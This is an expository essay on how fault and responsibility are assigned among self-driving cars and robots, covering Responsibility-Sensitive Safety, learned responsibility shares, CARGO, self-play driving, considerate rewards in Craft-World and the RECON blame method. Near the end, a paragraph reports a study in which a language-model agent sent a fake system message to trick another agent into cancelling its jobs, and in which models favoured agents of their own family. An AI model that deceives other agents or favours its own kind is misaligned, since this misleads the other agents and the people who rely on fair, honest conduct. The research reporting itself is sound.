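Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and the follower must then make a "proper response". The follower may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A driver who does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than B. The proof is by induction. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is by definition still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a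 crash. The response ends with the car either stopped or at a safe distance, and the same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment.

In traffic, the car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each neighbour and follows the strictest one. This works because the rules never require opposite actions. If they also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

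### Cutting in, giving way and stepping into the road

RSS treats distance along the road and distance across it separately, because always blaming the car behind would be unfair to a driver who has just been cut off. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe, and whichever became unsafe last determines who must act. When one car follows another in the same lane, the sideways distance is already unsafe, so the follower must brake when it gets too close. When a car in the next lane is only a few metres ahead, the distance along the road is already unsafe, so that car must stop moving sideways if it starts to cut in. If it cuts in anyway and the car behind hits it, the driver who cut in is at fault.

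In the racing game Gran Turismo, an agent in front could exploit a simple rule for assigning fault by braking early and letting the follower hit it. RSS closes this loophole only in part. The car in front may brake at up to the assumed maximum at any time, for any reason, and the driver behind should have left enough room. But under the fifth rule, once the follower has failed to respond properly, the car in front must take evasive action if it can do so without breaking the other rules.

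Where two routes cross, one has priority. A car on the other route is at a safe distance as long as it could still stop before entering the junction. But a driver with priority still may not hit someone who is already in the way. For example, if a car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red, a driver approaching on green must stop if there is room.

Pedestrians have priority on a residential street. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a person standing in the road might start to walk in any direction. If the person takes half a second to respond and can speed up or slow down by 2 m/s², they could cover 50 cm before stopping, so a car must be able to stop before it comes within 50 cm of them. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may drive at normal speed. It must brake if the person steps out while there is still room to stop, but under RSS,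 the car is not responsible if they step out later and it hits them.

The fourth rule concerns people and cars that the driver cannot see. A driver who had to assume that a very fast car might be hidden behind every building could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets drivers assume that hidden road users keep to reasonable speeds, which can depend on the place and on who has priority. A driver passing a parked car may likewise assume that no child will run out from behind it. This assumption is questionable outside a school, where a careful driver would slow down in case one did. A regulator could require more caution there by adjusting the maximum speeds that drivers assume for hidden road users.

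Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, collisions provably cannot occur if everyone follows all the rules. On a real road, where some people tailgate or look at their phones, the proof guarantees only that a car that follows the rules will not be at fault in a crash. Even that guarantee requires the car to perceive its surroundings correctly and its brakes to work.

### Keeping the constraint outside the learned policy

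A year before RSS, the same researchers explained in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) why they did not want to leave safety to a learned policy. Their example is a car learning to overtake. The reward is −r for an episode with an accident and between −1 and 1 for any other episode. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average reward by about pr. When pr is much smaller than 1, training may favour a reckless policy that completes more overtakes. To get the accident rate down to p, the designer must make r much larger than 1/p.

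A penalty that large makes the reward extremely noisy. Its variance, a measure of how widely it scatters around its average, is roughly pr². If p is one in a million and r is ten million, accidents lower the average reward by 10 points per episode, but the variance is about 10⁻⁶ × (10⁷)² = 10⁸. Estimating the average to within about one point would take a hundred million episodes. Most batches of training data would contain no accident, so reckless driving would look good. In the rare batch with an accident, that one episode would outweigh all the others.

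Training algorithms often reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, but this doesn't help here because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate. A constrained Markov decision process, which measures cost separately from reward, avoids the huge penalty, but accidents remain just as rare, so the algorithm would still have to run about a million episodes, on average, to see one.

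The researchers therefore split the policy in two. The learned part chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position in or between lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner, which does not learn, then looks for the path that best fits these Desires. If the learned part chooses to give way, for example, the planner favors paths that reach the crossing point at least half a second after the other car. The planner's hard constraints rule out any path that leaves the road or comes close to another car's predicted position at about the same time, however well the path fits the Desires.

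The example was a double merge, in which cars arrive from two sides and some from each side have to cross to the other. The team first trained the learned part to imitate human drivers, then improved it by self-play in a simulator. They divided the simulated cars into two groups and trained one while keeping the other fixed, swapping roles over ten rounds. The software and data were proprietary, and the researchers called the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. The result is evidence that the design can work, but it doesn't establish how often the design prevents crashes.

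This early version was also weaker than RSS. It relied on predicting where other cars would go, and in the demonstration each planned path covered only one second. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop, so a path can be collision-free for one second and still lead to a crash that braking cannot prevent. RSS replaces the predictions with limits on how others may behave, and its following distance leaves enough room to stop completely.

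### Assumed brakes, excess caution and disputed fault

The guarantee can fail if the assumed values are wrong. In the 56.5 m example, a leader that brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 stops in five metres less. A follower that accelerates during the response time and then brakes only at the required minimum would hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that choosing a very high value makes a car too cautious. If the leader could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would be 81.5 m, the same as for a stationary car. They propose that regulators set the values, with different ones for human drivers and machines, and for dry, wet and icy roads. This would make the choice public, but regulators would still have to decide how much extra risk to accept for smoother traffic.

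Too much caution can also cause problems. A car that leaves a 56.5 m gap in heavy traffic invites other drivers to move into it, and then has to drop back. The researchers count overly defensive driving as a failure because it confuses other drivers and blocks the road. For example, they reject a rule that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust.

Fault can remain unclear even when everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose one car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car. The follower has no room to swerve and hits the stationary car. Under RSS, the follower was entitled to assume that the driver in front would leave enough room to stop. That driver didn't, but wasn't part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such an accident may have no clearly responsible party. The stewards who judged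 Gran Turismo Sophy's races could consider the context in such cases, whereas a fixed rule can only account for context that someone anticipated.

### Learning each driver's share of responsibility

Another approach is to measure how drivers divide the work of avoiding a crash. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cosner, Chen and colleagues object that RSS and similar methods rely on worst-case or fixed assumptions about other drivers. They estimated each driver's share of responsibility from the Boston recordings in the public nuScenes dataset.

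The method uses a control barrier function, a formula for the safety margin between two cars. The margin is the shortest distance there would be between the cars over the next second if both drove straight at constant speed, minus 0.4 m. The cars are safe as long as the margin is zero or more. The controller limits how fast the margin can shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin approaches zero.

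Suppose the margin is shrinking 2 m/s too fast. An even split requires each driver to correct 1 m/s of this by braking or steering. If the follower's responsibility share is +0.5 and the leader's is −0.5, the follower must correct 1.5 m/s and the leader 0.5 m/s. The total is still 2 m/s, so the cars stay safe if both drivers make these corrections. A worst-case rule instead requires the follower to allow for anything the leader might do. If the leader could make the margin shrink another 3 m/s faster, the follower would have to correct 5 m/s alone.

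The researchers trained a neural network to find shares of responsibility that the recorded drivers had met. The recordings do not show whether a driver braked to avoid a crash or simply to turn, so training favours the largest shares consistent with what drivers did. The resulting assignments are sensible. The network usually gives more responsibility to the car behind, and it makes a car waiting at a junction responsible for staying out of the way of one already crossing.

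The team then tested the shares in 120 simulated scenarios of ten seconds each. They added 1 m/s² of acceleration to a human-like driving model to make it drive irresponsibly, and used each version of the safety rule to correct its driving.

| | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that breaks the rule | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
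| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

The worst-case rule conflicts with 44 per cent of what human drivers did, which supports the complaint about excess caution. But that figure does not show how cautious RSS is, because RSS assumes limits on other drivers' behaviour, whereas the worst-case rule assumes they will do the worst they can. The safety comparison is much weaker evidence. If the percentages count scenarios, they correspond to one, three and one out of 120, and a difference of two could easily be chance.

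Cosner and colleagues also applied the learned shares to two crashes. In one, a car ran into another from behind at a junction, and they blamed the car behind. In the other, a car turned onto a road in front of a second car, which kept accelerating and hit it. They considered the turn irresponsible but ultimately blamed the accelerating driver. They describe this analysis as subjective, and another reader could weigh the two mistakes differently.

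Human drivers may also divide responsibility in more than one way. When two cars reach a junction together, either may give way. A model that predicts a single answer may settle on an even split, although in practice one driver usually goes first. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) therefore presents a model that estimates how likely each division is. It defines responsibility as how far a driver departs, to keep everyone safe, from what they would have done alone. In an artificial test, two agents met in a corridor and split responsibility roughly 80 to 20, with each equally likely to take the larger share. The model recovered both possibilities.

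The real data came from five minutes of drone footage of one junction. Nobody knows the true shares of responsibility there, so the researchers tested whether the estimated shares could predict where the cars would be over the next second. Assuming that every driver did what they wanted gave an average error of 0.41 m. The versions with responsibility shares reduced the error to between 0.18 and 0.22 m, but a similar model that predicted the drivers' actions directly reduced it to 0.14 m.

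Good predictions are also weak evidence that the shares are right. The two responsibility models with the lowest average errors had learned to give every driver the same share in every situation. Most cars in the footage moved at nearly constant speed, so a model could predict their motion well without learning anything about who gives way.

Even with much more data, learned responsibility shares would describe how people drive rather than how they should drive. If most people in a city tailgate, a model trained there will assign following drivers less responsibility than a safety engineer would want. The engineer could use the recordings to check whether the RSS values are realistic, but would need a separate reason to accept the recorded driving habits.

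### CARGO: fault as avoidable risk

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses fault to decide how much to change each agent's policy during training. Several self-driving cars learn together to merge onto a motorway among simulated human drivers, who follow standard traffic formulas with small random variations. The paper models the task as a constrained decision process in which each learning car has its own cost budget. The cost includes short times to collision as well as crashes, so the agents receive a training signal long before an accident. This eases the problem of learning from crashes, which are rare.

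The method estimates fault by comparing what a car did with what a safer version of its policy, called the reference policy, would have done. For each possible action, a model generates eight possible futures, and the action's "tail risk" is the average cost of the worst two. The reference policy chooses less risky actions more often but otherwise stays close to the current policy. A car's responsibility is the tail risk of its action minus the reference policy's average tail risk, or zero if the action was safer than that average.

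For example, suppose a car is equally likely to accelerate or slow down. Accelerating has a tail risk of 2 to the car, slowing down has a tail risk of 1, and neither affects others. With the study's settings, the reference policy slows down 73 per cent of the time, for an average risk of 1.27. The car's responsibility is therefore 0.73 if it accelerates and zero if it slows down. If a human driver is swerving into the lane and both actions have a risk of 2, the car has no responsibility for either choice. A penalty for every collision, like the one in Gran Turismo, does not distinguish between risk the car could have reduced and risk it could not.

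The reference policy stays close to the current one, so the more often a policy takes the dangerous action, the lower its responsibility score for that action. If the car in the example already accelerates 99 per cent of the time, the reference policy accelerates 97 per cent of the time, and the car's responsibility for accelerating falls to about 0.03. This makes the score a poor measure of blame, though it need not cause more crashes, because the cost budgets still apply in training.

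The algorithm first looks for a policy that earns more reward. If that policy's estimated costs are too close to the budget, the algorithm adjusts the policy, requiring cars that are more responsible for the risk to reduce it more. If no adjustment satisfies every requirement, the algorithm drops the requirements based on responsibility and tries again. If that also fails, it keeps the old policy.

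Teng and colleagues tested the method at three traffic densities, with 300 episodes at each. In the densest traffic, with eight to ten vehicles, every car on the ramp merged without a collision in 31.00 per cent of episodes, compared with 18.67 per cent for the best competing method. The crash rate was 56 per cent lower than that of the safest competitor, but only 14 per cent lower in light traffic. Many of the dense-traffic episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge, so a car that waits too long on the ramp can lower the crash rate without merging.

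These results concern fault among machines more than between machines and people. CARGO assigns responsibility only to the learning cars and calculates risk only for them. Danger to a human driver counts towards that risk if a learning car is also in danger, but the agent may receive no penalty for a manoeuvre that makes two human drivers behind it collide.

### Self-play without a rule of fault

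In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) took almost the opposite approach, training a driving policy entirely in simulation without formal rules of fault, human driving data or a separate safety planner. The reward encourages each agent to reach its destination, avoid collisions and stay in its lane, and it penalizes harsh movements and running red lights or stop signs.

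Up to 150 agents share each simulated town, and one neural network controls them all. The simulator gives each agent different reward weights, so some are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. An agent can see the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their goals or reward weights, so it has to learn to cope with drivers it cannot predict. Varied practice partners also helped Gran Turismo Sophy avoid collisions.

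The policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. An agent that drives this much will see many unusual accidents, which partly addresses the earlier concern about rare events. But 9,500 years is about 83 million hours, a twelfth of the billion hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered necessary to demonstrate their target. Training at this scale also does not address their objection that a simulator may not show how people react to an unfamiliar style of driving.

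The trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that this figure comes from a self-play evaluation, so the surrounding drivers were copies of the same policy. The Apple team also tested it on three outside benchmarks, where it beat specialised systems without further training. No person had to react to the agent in these tests either. Two of the benchmarks use recordings of real traffic, but simple driving formulas control the other cars once a test begins.

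The team used fault again when interpreting the results. In the Waymax benchmark, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or about 1 in 240. The researchers examined each collision and attributed 55.6 per cent to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated cars, such as swerving into the agent. Another 41.7 per cent came from scenarios that began with a collision already in progress. They judged the remaining five, about 1 in 8,800 scenarios, to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In nuPlan, another benchmark, they blamed none of 15 collisions on the policy. Some of these exclusions are clearly reasonable, since no driver can avoid a crash that has already happened. But the policy's reported collision rate in Waymax changes by a factor of 37 depending on which crashes count, and its developers decided which to count.

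Later work has found limits to self-play. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce the method with different software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but the resulting policies did not perform as well as the original. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies the gap between self-play and human behaviour as a main obstacle on real roads, because people may find it hard to predict a policy that maximises its reward. *SHRED* (2026) notes that the simulated pedestrians and cyclists in the Apple study moved by the same equations as cars. A policy trained with them has therefore had no practice with someone who steps sideways off a kerb.

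Adding a little human driving data to training can reduce at-fault collisions, but training on a greater variety of roads reduced them much more, at least in simulated traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 28.9 per cent among simulated drivers. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate to 16.8 per cent, although adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8 per cent. Training on 50,000 maps without human data reduced it to 3.8 per cent.

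### Driverless cars on public roads

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has road evidence that these simulations lack. Its published comparisons have found that its driverless cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, so they do not depend on judging who caused each one. Waymo's system is not a pure reinforcement learning agent, and its record does not test any one method described here.

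Crash counts also leave out misconduct that happens to hurt nobody, such as when a driverless car ignores a construction closure and drives into the closed lanes. The five RSS rules concern collisions, so they allow this as long as the car keeps a safe distance from everyone there.

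## Craft-World: rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

A robot can avoid every collision and still leave a building worse for the people who use it next. For example, it might lock a storeroom and drive off with the only key. Penalties such as relative reachability can miss this because they protect only the agent's own options, and a robot that keeps the key loses none of those when it locks other people out.

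These penalties can also discourage changes that people would welcome. Dario Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that side effects matter mainly because they harm others, so an agent need not avoid one that everybody likes. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) build on this observation by rewarding an agent for how well others can do in the state it leaves behind.

### Swapping places with a cat

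An earlier method estimated the interests of others from the agent's own experience. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, extended deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each action. After every step, their program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and its neighbour have swapped places, and estimates how much reward the agent would expect there. The agent then chooses actions to maximise a weighted average:

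β × (its own expected reward) + (1 − β) × (its expected reward in the other's place),

where β is a selfishness weight between 0 and 1. At β = 1, this is ordinary deep Q-learning.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned a point for each step it stayed operative, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, while a harmed cat left the room. The cat was the only danger, so a selfish robot could make itself safer by getting rid of it. Less selfish robots learned more slowly, but they eventually survived without harming the cat, even though the reward included no penalty for harming it. They had learned that collisions were bad for them, and the imagined swap extended this to the cat.

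The method's weakness is that it assumes others want what the agent wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. The program also needed the cat's location even when the robot could not see it.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that empathy and a side-effect penalty can conflict. Its gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The task rewards the agent only for reaching a goal quickly. On the way, the agent can smash vats or fall into one itself, which gives it some experience of being stuck. In the simplest layout with a trapped person, an agent with only a side-effect penalty left 99.7 per cent of the vats intact and rescued the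 person in 0.3 per cent of episodes. Adding an empathy reward raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent. When the vat was empty, the agent with the combined reward still left 99.2 per cent of vats intact. The original empathic method rescued people mainly when they were close to the agent's shortest route.

### The considerate reward and the doll

Alamdari and colleagues have the designer supply a set of value functions instead of assuming that everyone wants similar things. A value function V gives the total future reward someone can expect from each state, given how they behave. Each function has a probability P(V), so the set can represent several people or several guesses about one person.

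In the basic version, the learning agent acts alone, and others use the environment after it stops. At ordinary steps it receives its own reward r₁ multiplied by a weight α₁. At the last step, when it stops in state s′, it receives

α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) + γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the value functions and γ is the discount factor. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else. If α₁ is zero, it ignores its own task reward.

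This formula averages over the others, which is only one way to combine their interests. The paper compares it with alternatives in a gridworld where several agents enter at different points. Each agent plays with a doll, then leaves it somewhere for the next agent, and loses a point for each step. A smaller version shows why the rules can lead to different choices. Suppose two agents will enter a corridor at the left end and one at the right end, eight steps away. The doll starts six steps from the left end. The learning agent's choices have the following values for the others, not counting its own steps.

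| Where the agent leaves the doll | Average return | Worst return | Average with no credit for improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | −2.67 | −8 | −6.67 |
| Middle | −4 | −4 | −5.33 |
| Where it was | −4.67 | −6 | −4.67 |

The average favours the left end because two of the three agents enter there. In the paper's larger grid, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, the agent also moves the doll closer to most of the other agents.

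The worst-case rule replaces the average with the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with nonzero probability. It puts the doll in the middle of the corridor, and in the paper it minimises the distance for the agent furthest away.

A third rule aims to avoid negative change by replacing each V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent loses reward for making someone worse off but gains none for making them better off. In the paper's grid, the agent leaves the doll where it is because moving it anywhere would harm one of the other agents. This rule is the closest of the rules to a conventional side-effect penalty, except that it measures what others lose.

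A designer can also give each agent i its own coefficient αᵢ and have the learning agent consider only whoever would be worst off. With equal coefficients and no doubt about what anyone wants, this worst-off rule gives the same answer as the worst-case rule, so the doll would go in the middle. The rules differ when the designer is unsure what someone wants, because the worst-case rule uses the most pessimistic guess about anyone, while the worst-off rule first averages the guesses about each agent.

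The worst-off rule multiplies each return by αᵢ before finding the lowest, so it can, oddly, favor the person with the smaller coefficient. If two people both expect a return of 10 and the designer gives them coefficients of 5 and 1, their weighted returns are 50 and 10, and the agent attends to the second person.

Finally, the others may be present while the agent is still working. It then receives a share of their expected reward at every step:

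r = α₁ r₁ + Σ αᵢ E[rᵢ],

where the sum runs over the other agents and E[rᵢ] is the expected reward of agent i at that step. In the doll example, this would give the agent a reason to hand over the doll sooner, since the others lose a point for each step they wait. With equal coefficients, it would otherwise favour the same place as the average.

### One key for two agents

Craft-World is a gridworld inspired by the video game Minecraft. To make a box, an agent must collect wood, a hammer and a key, then take them to a factory. There is only one key, and agents can store it in just two places.

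Alamdari and colleagues first had the agents work one after the other and trained the learning agent with 700 values of α₂ between 0 and 7. When α₂ was zero, it left with the key, so the next agent could not make its box. With a small positive α₂, it returned the key on its way out. At higher values, it also carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the next agent, although it lost an extra 12 points by leaving the wood there. The combined reward of the two agents was highest at an intermediate value of α₂. Above that value, the learning agent gave up at least as many points as it saved the other agent.

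In another experiment, both agents were present at once. The other agent followed fixed rules: it took the key if it was available, returned it after making a box, and waited if the key was missing. With α₁ = 1, the learning agent settled on one of three policies.

| Policy of the learning agent | Its own return | Return of the other agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
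| Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The learning agent maximises its own return plus α₂ times the other agent's return. It therefore prefers returning the key to leaving with it when

−25 − 33α₂ > −24 − 123α₂,

which simplifies to 90α₂ > 1, or α₂ > 1/90. Returning the key costs the agent 1 point and saves the other 90, so a very small coefficient is enough.

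It prefers to let the other agent go first when

−33 − 25α₂ > −25 − 33α₂,

or α₂ > 1. Waiting costs the learning agent 8 points and saves the other agent 8, so it is worthwhile only if the other agent's points count for more than its own. At exactly α₂ = 1, the agent is indifferent. Equal concern is enough to make it share the key but does not determine who should go first.

The low threshold of 1/90 depends on the designers' choice of penalty. The other agent's return of −123 includes −100 for failing to make a box, which leaves −23 for everything else. If the penalty for failure were only −10, its return would be −33 whether or not the learning agent brought the key back. Returning the key would then never be worth the extra step. The learning agent would leave with the key until α₂ reached 9/8, and above that it would let the other agent go first.

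### Whose values, and on what scale?

In these experiments, the researchers trained the other agents in advance or wrote their rules by hand, so they already knew those agents' goals. To learn what real people want, Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they did not try to obtain realistic value functions. They acknowledge that an agent with inaccurate value functions could make people worse off while its designers believed it was helping.

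An appendix to *Be Considerate* describes a version that uses only information about whether others could start a given task, not how much they would gain from it. In the example, five agents may later need a key to collect packages from a mail room. The learning agent can leave the key in a nearby room that two of them can enter, in another room that four can enter, or in a distant common area open to all. It chose the nearby room at α₂ = 1, the room open to four at α₂ = 5 and the common area at α₂ = 25.

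These choices follow from α₂, the weight the agent gives to access. At α₂ = 5, raising access from 80 to 100 per cent is worth 5 × 0.2 = 1 point, so the agent will not take more than one extra step for the last person. The people with the least access are therefore the first to lose out when α₂ is too low. If one of them uses a wheelchair and can enter only the common area, a designer would probably want to make access a fixed requirement.

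Comparing utilities across people is also difficult. Measuring the other Craft-World agent's rewards in units ten times smaller would multiply all its returns by ten and lower the switching points from 1/90 and 1 to 1/900 and 1/10, even though the agents' situation would be the same. A designer has no natural unit for people's utilities, and someone who exaggerates every inconvenience will get more consideration. Alamdari and colleagues note that the caring coefficients could correct for differences in scale, but choosing the right correction raises the same problem.

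The sequential formula can make never finishing an agent's best choice. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99, α₂ is 10 and the next agent expects a return of −33. If the learning agent leaves at once, its return is −1 − 0.99 × 10 × 33, or about −328. If it stays forever, its return is −(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …), or −100. The agent therefore does better by never leaving, even though the next agent then never gets a turn. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent always has some way to finish. Their experiments used no discounting. The formula for simultaneous play is less prone to the problem because it counts the others' waiting as it happens.

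All the formulas also assume that others follow fixed policies. In Craft-World, an agent with α₂ above 1 can safely wait, because the other agent always takes the key and brings it back. But if both agents had learned to go second, each could be left waiting for the other. As in the doorway example, people might take advantage of a robot that always gives way.

Language-model agents already face a similar problem. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave an AI agent a shared computing queue with just enough capacity to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second AI agent then joined and could make no progress unless the first gave up some of its places. Grok 4.3 was the most willing of five models to do so, 17 percentage points ahead of the least willing. When refused, the newcomer occasionally tried deception, which the other agent generally recognised.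 In one case, a Gemini agent sent a fake system message saying the simulation had ended and telling the other agent to cancel its jobs.

Nobody had given these models caring coefficients, and the researchers could not tell whether concern for the other agent explained the behaviour. But in every setting they tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated agents from their own model family better than other agents. A designer who writes down the coefficients can at least inspect them for such favouritism.

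### The robot chef and Alice's garden

Two years after presenting the considerate reward, the Toronto group connected it to pluralistic alignment, the aim of making an AI system fit the varied values of many people. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent should pursue its goals in ways that contribute to the group's welfare and protect other people's ability to pursue theirs, but need not conform to everyone's preferences or to social norms.

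Their example is a robot chef in a student kitchen. It should clean up, leave some milk for others and avoid contaminating food that a student with a severe allergy might eat. Suppose the allergic student would lose 100 points from contamination and the robot would lose 4 by cleaning the pan. With α₂ = 1 and 20 students, not cleaning would lower the average by 5 points, so the robot cleans. With 40 students, the average would fall by only 2.5 because the same harm is averaged over more people, so the robot leaves the pan dirty even though the allergic student is in just as much danger. The worst-case rule would protect the student in both kitchens, but it would also let a student with extreme but trivial dislikes dictate how the robot cooks.

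The 2024 paper contains no new experiments. It repeats an example from 2021 in which Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks through her garden, which lies on the shortest path to an exit. An agent that ignores Alice walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1 on Alice's points, it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because sparing Alice another 20-point loss is now worth 200. The fence forces Bob, who also wants to reach the exit, to take the longer path. The agent gives Bob's extra steps the same weight as its own, but there are far too few of them to change its decision.

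The paper suggests fairer ways of combining interests, such as giving more weight to people with lower expected returns, or voting. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that some conflicts may have no fair solution in a single episode, but that people can be satisfied over time, for example by taking turns or queuing. In Craft-World, where the agents share a key, going first is worth 8 points, so two agents that alternate would share the benefit equally. A reward that covers only one episode cannot represent this, because it does not record who went first last time.

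### Side effects that no robot causes alone

The considerate reward concerns one learning agent, but some harm arises only when several act together. For example, one robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may bother nobody, but three at once keep people out. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) analyzes only single agents and leaves such cases aside because of what ethicists call "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of dividing responsibility in large groups.

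Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, propose a method called RECON for teams of robots. Each robot has its own task, and the others do not affect its movements or its task reward. The robots are linked only by a joint penalty R_N(s), which depends on the state of the whole team. The method has four steps:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task, ignoring side effects.
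2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty that these plans would produce together.
3. A second central component divides the penalty among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, with its task as the first priority and its share of the penalty as the second.

The monitor relies on its designers or on human feedback to identify which joint states are harmful. In an earlier paper, *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues had the robots coordinate their choices directly. Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider this impractical for large teams.

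To divide the penalty, RECON compares the current state with "counterfactual neighbours". These are states that differ only in features that robots can change and that matter for the side effect, such as the size of the shelf a robot carries. The robots' locations stay the same. For each robot, RECON finds the lowest penalty that this robot could have brought about by changing its own features. Its raw blame is

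bᵢ = ½ [R* + ε + R_N(s) − min R_N(s′)],

where the minimum is over the robot's reachable counterfactual neighbours s′, R* is the highest joint penalty possible and ε is a tiny constant. Its share of the penalty is then

Bᵢ = R_N(s) × bᵢ / Σ bⱼ,

so the shares add up to the whole penalty.

Suppose robots A and B carry large shelves in a corridor and robot C carries a small one. The joint penalty is 8, and the highest possible penalty, R*, is 12. If either A or B had carried a small shelf, the penalty would have been 5, but C could not have reduced it. The raw blame is ½(12 + 3) = 7.5 for A and B, and ½ × 12 = 6 for C. A and B therefore receive 2.86 points each, and C receives 2.29. The order is sensible, but C gets 29 per cent of the blame for a penalty it could not have reduced. This happens because RECON adds R* to every robot's raw blame to avoid negative values.

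Checking one robot at a time also fails when more robots contribute to a harm than are needed to cause it. If two large shelves are enough to block the corridor and three robots carry one each, no single robot could have cleared it. Every robot's difference is then zero, and RECON splits the penalty equally among the team, including robots at the other end of the warehouse. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for tracing responsibility in systems of many AI agents, describes the same weakness in tests that suppress one agent at a time. It instead suppresses groups of agents up to a stated size. If it finds no cause, it reports the largest group size it tested and does not clear anyone of responsibility.

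Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over all the groups it could join, handle redundancy better. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) uses them to divide the effect of an action among the agents through which it spreads. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rejected Shapley values because calculating them exactly soon requires a lot of computation, since 25 robots can form more than 33 million groups.

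The researchers tested RECON in three simulated settings: underwater robots that can damage coral, kitchen robots that may bring food near rubbish bins, and warehouse robots that block corridors. The half of the robots with the most blame planned again. RECON reduced the joint penalty more than the other methods across different team sizes. The researchers also ran a version of the underwater task with two small wheeled robots. With their original plans, the robots spent 40 per cent of their time in harmful states. The best version of RECON, which also predicts penalties for states outside the original plans, reduced this to 10 per cent. A baseline called "considerate reward" raised it to 47 per cent.

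This is weak evidence against the method of Alamdari and colleagues, because the baseline changes it substantially. The baseline replaces other people's expected returns with the part of the joint penalty that RECON assigns to the other robots, R_N − Bᵢ, and leaves out the robot's own share. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the poor result to robots becoming less cautious when their penalties shrink. A closer comparison would give each robot the value functions of the people who need the corridor.

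### Should the task come first?

RECON ranks its objectives lexicographically, meaning that a robot puts its task first and reduces side effects only by choosing among plans that are good enough for that task. The designer sets the slack, which is how much task reward the robot may give up. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) had used this arrangement for single agents.

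An agent with no slack considers side effects only when choosing between equally good ways of doing its task. In Craft-World, the learning agent loses one point by returning the key, so if it put its task strictly first, it would leave with the key and the other agent would lose 90 points. One point of slack would be enough to prevent this. In a warehouse, a robot without slack will block a corridor to save a single step, however many people are waiting. Rustagi and Saisubramanian report that some side effects remained even after every robot had replanned, because the robots could not avoid them while doing their tasks optimally. They regard this as a feature of the problem rather than a limitation of RECON, but it also depends on the decision to put the task first.

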